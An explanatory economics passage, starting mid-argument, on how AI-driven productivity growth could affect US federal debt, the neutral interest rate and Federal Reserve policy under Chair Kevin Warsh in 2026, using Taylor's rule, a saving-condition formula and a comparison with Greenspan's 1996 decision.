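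The op-ed's conclusion requires Medicare and Medicaid spending to respond very strongly to GDP growth. Federal revenue is about 17.6 percent of GDP, and the two programs cost a little over 6 percent. If GDP rose 1 percent, spending on them would have to rise almost 3 percent to use up the new revenue. The op-ed's model also raises the interest rate on federal debt, which would use up some of that revenue. CBO assumes a much weaker long-run response, in which spending per beneficiary grows with GDP per person plus a set amount.

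An arms race would affect the budget less. The $350 billion in the Brookings estimate is 1.4 percent of projected ten-year deficits, about the same as CBO's most expensive 0.1-point scenario.

### Whether Congress would keep the savings

Most of the long-run improvement in debt comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and Congress has rarely let that happen for long. Dynan and colleagues find that revenue and nondefense appropriations show no trend as a share of GDP over the past six decades, and defense spending shows none over the past three. In their scenario with 0.5 percentage point of extra TFP growth, appropriations fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. Retirees' incomes also fall relative to workers', and families pay a larger share of their income in tax.

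Voters may object to all of these changes. Teachers, engineers and nurses earn more when wages rise elsewhere, so the government would have to pay more to maintain the quality of its services. Median personal income after inflation has risen more than 50 percent in fifty years, yet there is still little public support for higher taxes or smaller benefits. If Congress let all noninterest spending grow as fast as the larger economy, about 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction would disappear, and debt would reach roughly 166 percent of GDP in 2056 instead of 136 percent.

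## What faster growth does to interest rate policy

Faster growth in potential GDP has two opposing effects on interest rates. It lets the economy produce more before prices start to rise, so the Federal Reserve can keep rates lower for a while. It also raises the neutral interest rate, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, so rates have to be higher for as long as the faster growth lasts.

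Before Kevin Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026, he argued that AI could let the Fed cut rates without raising inflation. But inflation has stayed well above the Fed's 2 percent target, and in September the Fed raised its rate by a quarter point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent.

### A simple policy rule

The output gap is actual GDP minus potential GDP, as a percentage of potential GDP. When the gap is positive, businesses compete for scarce workers and materials, and wages and prices rise faster. When it is negative, some workers and machines are idle, and inflation tends to slow.

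In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a rule that combines the output gap with inflation and the neutral rate:

interest rate = r* + π + 0.5 × (π − 2) + 0.5 × y

- r* is the neutral interest rate.
- π is inflation over the past year, and 2 is the Fed's target for it.
- y is the output gap.

If the neutral rate is 1 percent, inflation is 3 percent and actual GDP is 1 percent above potential, the rule gives a policy rate of 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 percent.

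The Fed doesn't follow this rule or any other mechanically. As Warsh (2026) said in *In Our Time*, a speech at the Fed's August conference in Jackson Hole, economists don't understand the economy precisely enough to rely on one. He also said that the Fed can observe economic activity but can only infer what the economy is able to supply. The rule still shows where an estimate of growth matters.

Suppose the Fed concludes that potential GDP has been growing 0.5 percentage points a year faster than it thought for the past two years. Potential GDP is then 1 percent larger than the Fed believed, while actual GDP is the same. The output gap in the example falls from 1 percent to zero, and the rule gives a rate of 4.5 percent instead of 5 percent. But this calculation assumes the neutral rate stays the same.

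### Why faster growth raises the neutral rate

The standard explanation starts with a household that can either spend a dollar this year or save it and spend 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the interest rate after inflation. An extra dollar is worth less to people who already spend a lot. If a household spends C, economists usually write the value of an extra dollar as C^(−θ), where θ measures how quickly that value falls. People also care a little less about next year than about this year, by a rate ρ. The household has no reason to save more or less when a dollar is worth the same either way:

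C₁^(−θ) = (1 + r) × C₂^(−θ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

If its spending grows at a rate g, then C₂ = C₁ × (1 + g), and the condition becomes:

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ

For small rates, this is approximately:

r ≈ ρ + θ × g

People who expect to be richer next year want to spend some of that money now. The economy hasn't produced the extra goods and services yet, so the interest rate has to rise until people are willing to wait. Businesses also push rates up by borrowing more to invest.

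In this formula, g is growth in spending per person. CBO's forecast of 1.8 percent GDP growth and 0.3 percent population growth implies a g of about 1.5 percent. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, the neutral rate would be 2.5 percent. Fed officials put it at about 1.1 percent, so the formula overestimates its level, partly because investors accept a low return on government bonds in exchange for safety and ease of sale.

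The formula is more useful for estimating changes. Economists often use values of θ between 1 and 2, so a 1 percentage point increase in growth would raise the neutral rate by 1 to 2 points. CBO's budget scenarios, in which interest rates rise by about as much as TFP growth, are close to the low end of that range.

The neutral rate also depends on the source of growth. If two economies both grow 1.8 percent a year, the one with fewer workers and more output per worker has faster growth per person, and therefore a higher neutral rate. CBO has moved its forecast in that direction since 2025, though only by about 0.1 percentage point.

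AI could also lower the neutral rate in ways that this simple version of the formula leaves out. If most of the gains go to wealthy households, who save a large share of their income, the supply of savings will grow. Workers who fear losing their jobs may also save more. The formula is still a reason to expect higher rates from an AI boom, but rates could rise by less than growth does.

### Which effect is larger

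The effect through the output gap depends on how much growth the Fed has already missed. The table uses Taylor's rule with θ set to 1 and assumes the Fed raises its estimate of potential growth by 0.5 percentage points a year. All effects are in percentage points.

| Years of faster growth the Fed had missed | Effect through the output gap | Effect through the neutral rate | Change in the interest rate |
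|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| 2 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

Only past growth that the Fed failed to notice gives it room to cut rates. Growth that it expects raises the neutral rate without creating idle capacity today. With θ at 1, the effect of idle capacity from unnoticed growth cancels the effect of a higher neutral rate after two years, or after one year in versions of the rule that put a weight of 1 instead of 0.5 on the output gap.

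The room to cut is also temporary. Lower rates encourage people to borrow and spend until actual GDP catches up with the higher estimate of potential GDP. After that, the interest rate is half a point higher than it would have been without the faster growth.

CBO's allowance for AI is too small to matter much for interest rate policy. An extra 0.1 point of growth changes the rate in the table by no more than 0.1 point, and the Fed normally moves in steps of 0.25. The White House's forecast would matter much more, because it has output per worker growing about 1.1 points a year faster than CBO expects, which would raise the neutral rate by about the same amount. The administration has nevertheless used the expected gains from AI to argue for lower rates. Lawder and Cowan wrote in February that CBO's small estimate undercut this argument, which Warsh had also adopted.

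### Warsh's argument for lower rates

Before his appointment, Warsh argued that AI could do a lot to lower inflation, according to *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* (Schmedders, 2026). Higher productivity holds down the cost of each item businesses sell, so they have less reason to raise prices.

Private employers' pay and benefits rose 3.3 percent in the year to June 2026, and output per hour rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter. The labor cost of producing a given amount therefore rose about 0.9 percent. If productivity had grown at its pre-pandemic rate of 1.5 percent, the same raises would have increased that cost by about 1.8 percent. Warsh's argument is right that faster productivity growth offsets more of the cost of raises, whether or not AI caused the faster growth.

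But consumer prices rose about 3.6 percent in the year to August, so most of the inflation comes from something other than labor costs. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, the staff attributed most of the increase in inflation over the past year to past tariffs, higher energy and input costs caused by geopolitical conflict, and higher prices for technology products, which they linked to the construction of AI data centers.

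As chair, Warsh hasn't taken the view that these price increases will pass, a view that could support cutting rates. He said in August that inflation doesn't necessarily return to target without action by the Fed, and that price increases were widespread. In the year to July, the prices of 54 percent of the goods and services in the Fed's preferred index rose by more than 3 percent, compared with a usual share of 32 percent over the two decades before the pandemic.

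Warsh is still optimistic about AI. In July, ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely 'big winner' in AI race* (2026) described him as bullish. He told the Jackson Hole conference that AI might be a new factor of production, alongside labor and capital, and set up a task force to study its effects on productivity and jobs. But he said the task force's recommendations would not affect current rate decisions.

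The September increase followed a few weeks later. In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh called productivity growth strong and said the Fed had "removed a dose of accommodation," meaning he thought rates had been low enough to stimulate the economy. After the Fed left rates unchanged on October 28, Warsh said financial conditions had tightened but that he still couldn't call them tight.

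In November Warsh returned to the subject at a San Francisco Fed conference on AI and productivity. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reported that he said AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. He also warned that AI could cause widespread job losses, or a fall in stock prices if AI investments disappoint. He didn't mention inflation. His current position is therefore that AI may raise growth substantially, but this isn't a reason to cut rates now.

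Taylor's rule shows how much faster the economy would have to grow to justify a rate cut. Inflation excluding food and energy was about 3.2 percent in August, and Fed officials estimate the neutral rate at about 1.1 percent. Unemployment of 4.1 percent is close to the 4.2 percent they consider normal, which suggests an output gap near zero. The rule then gives 1.1 + 3.2 + 0.6 = 4.9 percent, 1 point above the Fed's current rate. For the rule to justify even the current rate, potential GDP would have to be about 2 percent larger than actual GDP. If growth 1 percentage point faster had also raised the neutral rate by 1 point, potential GDP would have to be about 4 percent larger.

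A gap of 2 to 4 percent is hard to reconcile with such low unemployment. Output per hour has grown quickly since 2022, but spending has grown too, so employers have kept almost all their workers busy.

### Demand before supply

Critics of the case for lower rates say that an AI boom adds to spending long before it adds to what the economy can produce. A data center under construction uses electricians, transformers and memory chips, but it doesn't produce anything until it opens. Businesses then need time to learn how to use its services.

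Suppose companies spend an extra 1 percent of GDP on data centers in the first year, 2 percent in the second, and so on up to 4 percent, where spending levels off. Each dollar spent adds 30 cents a year to what the economy can produce, starting two years later. In the fourth year, this spending adds 4 percent to demand but only 0.9 percent to capacity. Capacity doesn't catch up until the seventh year.

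Imports shorten the delay. If two-thirds of the spending goes to foreign factories, as with the hardware in a modern data center, the boom adds only about 1.3 percent to demand for American output in the fourth year, and capacity overtakes demand in the fifth. But American buyers still pay more when data centers around the world compete for the same chips.

The real boom is smaller than the one in the invented numbers, but it is still large. Warsh said in August that business investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software had grown about 9 percent in a year, the most since 2021. He also said that AI probably accounted for more than half of this year's growth in capital spending. Carollo and colleagues found that software prices have also risen, possibly because companies have added AI features to their products. They expect the prices of some data center components to rise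 further while demand exceeds production capacity, though they think higher productivity could eventually reduce inflation.

Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, also distinguishes the near term from the long run. He calls Warsh's view a bet on the long run at a time when AI is clearly adding to inflation. According to Rugaber, many of Warsh's colleagues agree that data centers are raising prices.

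Expectations can also add to demand. Households whose stocks have risen, or who expect AI to raise their incomes, may spend more before the extra income arrives. This follows from the saving condition, since people who expect to be richer want to spend more now. A believable forecast of faster growth can therefore itself raise inflation.

The Washington Examiner op-ed *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth*, about the Jackson Hole speech, warns of the opposite mistake. If the Fed underestimates how much the economy can produce, it will raise rates too far and discourage the investment that would expand capacity. The economy could then grow as slowly as the Fed had assumed.

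This is a real risk, but so far higher rates seem to be hurting other industries more than AI. Warsh said in August that housing and agriculture were under strain while corporate borrowing was strong, and in October he expected third-quarter business investment to have grown at about a double-digit pace. If the Fed raises rates because of data centers, the main effect may be that fewer houses are built.

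### What Greenspan did in the 1990s

The Fed has faced this choice before. In September 1996, unemployment was 5.2 percent, lower than most economists then thought possible without rising inflation, and several officials wanted to raise rates. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair, persuaded the committee to wait.

Greenspan believed that productivity was growing faster than the modest rate in official statistics. Profits were high and prices were stable even though wages were rising, which made sense only if workers were producing more per hour than reported. The data also implied that productivity had been falling for years in many service industries, even though those industries were buying large numbers of computers. Greenspan inferred that potential GDP was growing faster than the Fed's staff estimated and that the output gap was therefore smaller.

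Alan Greenspan was right in 1996 that productivity was growing faster than official data showed, and statisticians later raised their estimates. Unemployment fell to about 4 percent by 2000 while inflation excluding food and energy stayed low. Supporters of lower rates today usually cite his decision not to raise rates in 1996.

But the Fed never cut rates because of the productivity boom. The table shows its main decisions over the next four years.

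| Date | Federal funds rate | Unemployment rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | 5.25 percent | 5.2 percent | Held because Greenspan suspected faster productivity growth |
| March 1997 | 5.5 percent | 5.2 percent | Raised because demand was strong |
| November 1998 | 4.75 percent | 4.4 percent | Cut three times that fall, after Russia's default and the near-collapse of a large hedge fund |
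| May 2000 | 6.5 percent | 4.0 percent | Raised six times in a year because demand was outrunning supply |

By early 2000, Greenspan was arguing that the boom had raised demand even faster than supply. Companies were investing heavily in new technology, and rising stock prices made households feel rich enough to spend more. He concluded that interest rates had to rise to slow demand to match supply. He had used the output gap to justify waiting in 1996, but his case for higher rates in 2000 was close to the neutral rate argument.

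The two situations also had very different starting points. The next table compares the month when Greenspan persuaded the Fed to wait with the month when Warsh's Fed raised rates.

| | September 1996 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate | 5.25 percent | 3.75–4 percent, after the increase |
| Inflation excluding food and energy | about 1.9 percent | about 3.2 percent |
| Federal funds rate minus that inflation | about 3.3 points | about 0.7 points |
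| Unemployment rate | 5.2 percent | 4.1 percent |

Greenspan was deciding whether to raise a rate that was already more than 3 points above inflation. Warsh's rate is barely above inflation, so keeping it unchanged stimulates the economy much more. Warsh also lacks the low inflation that Greenspan had as evidence of spare capacity in the economy.

Other conditions helped in the 1990s. The labor force was growing more than 1 percent a year, computer prices were falling quickly, the dollar was strong, and the federal budget moved from deficit to surplus. Today the labor force is hardly growing, some computer parts are getting more expensive, and the government is borrowing about 6 percent of GDP a year. The September minutes report that the dollar had fallen against other major currencies, which makes imports more expensive.

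The comparison holds better for the uncertainty in the data. In October, Warsh said officials had revised growth in the first half of 2026 up from 1.8 to 2.4 percent. An economist who trusted the first figure would have underestimated both output and productivity growth, much as the Fed's staff did in 1996.

Overestimating growth can lead a central bank to set interest rates too low. US productivity growth slowed around 1973, but the Fed continued for years to estimate potential GDP from the faster trend of earlier decades. It therefore believed the economy had more idle capacity than it did, and set rates too low as inflation rose. If a central bank overestimates growth by 1 percentage point a year for five years, it underestimates the output gap by about 5 percent of potential GDP. Under Taylor's rule, that error would lower the interest rate by 2.5 points. The bank would also overestimate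 the neutral rate by 1 point, which would leave the interest rate 1.5 points too low.

### What the Fed and bond investors expect

The Federal Reserve officials who set interest rates publish projections every three months. In March 2026 they raised their estimate of long-run growth from 1.8 percent, which had matched CBO's, to 2.0 percent. The table gives their median projections, with December and March figures from Newsquawk's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* and June figures from Yardeni Research.

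| Median projection, percent | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth in real GDP | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Long-run interest rate | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Inflation in 2026 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Interest rate at the end of 2026 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The long-run interest rate of 3.1 percent includes 2 percent inflation, so the neutral rate is about 1.1 percent. Officials raised their growth estimate by 0.2 percentage points and their interest rate estimate by 0.1. Both rose, as the saving condition predicts, although rounding alone could explain a change of 0.1 point.

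Growth is only one influence on the neutral rate. FRED's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Fed Funds Rate* begins at 4.3 percent in January 2012. The median fell to 2.5 percent in 2019 and rose to 3.0 percent by the end of 2024, while officials' estimate of long-run growth hardly changed. Something else, such as government borrowing or a smaller supply of savings, must have caused most of that rise.

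Warsh submitted no projections in June, according to the FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026), so these medians come from the other 18 officials.

In September, Federal Reserve officials projected that their policy interest rate would end the year at 4.1 percent, according to *美联储FOMC经济预期* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. The newspaper gives their median growth projections as 2.3 percent for 2026, 2.4 percent for 2027 and 2.2 percent for 2028. The officials expect faster growth than CBO does in 2027 and 2028, and higher interest rates than they did in the spring.

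A year-end rate of 4.1 percent implied one more quarter-point increase after September. The Fed left rates unchanged in October, but Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board, and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted for an immediate increase, as Gioino (2026) reported in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented together*. Inflation accelerated in October, and many of Warsh's colleagues signaled support for further increases. By December 1, financial markets had fully priced in a quarter-point increase on December 9, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). CBO's February forecast had assumed that the Fed would cut rates once in 2026.

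Longer-term rates have moved even further from CBO's forecast. CBO assumed that the ten-year Treasury yield would average 4.1 percent in 2026 and 4.3 percent in 2027, but it was 5.2 percent in late September and still 4.98 percent on December 1. In October, Ma reported that long-term yields had reached their highest level in 24 years.

Ma lists several causes: a strong economy, expected rate increases, high oil prices, heavy borrowing by companies building data centers, and the size of the federal debt. The September minutes include most of the same causes and add uncertainty about the Treasury's bond buyback program. According to the minutes, yields on Treasury securities maturing in two to ten years had risen about 0.35 percentage point since the July meeting. At longer maturities, most of the increase came from inflation-adjusted rates rather than expected inflation.

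That pattern is consistent with a higher neutral rate, but it doesn't show that investors expect faster growth. Data center companies and the Treasury are competing for the same savings, which would raise inflation-adjusted rates even if AI never raised productivity. Federal debt alone probably explains only a small part of the difference from CBO's forecast, which was 1.1 points in late September. By Swagel's rule of thumb, ten more years of projected borrowing would add about 0.3 point to long-term rates.

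Investors also expect the Fed to raise rates more than officials have projected. The two-year Treasury yield, which roughly reflects the average Fed rate investors expect over the next two years, was 4.77 percent on December 1, nearly a point above the Fed's current rate. The ten-year yield is almost 2 points above the 3.1 percent that Fed officials expect in the long run. Part of that gap is the extra return investors want for lending for ten years. If the rest reflects a neutral rate above 1.1 percent after inflation, the Fed's current rate stimulates the economy more than officials think, and a cut would add to inflation even if AI raises growth.
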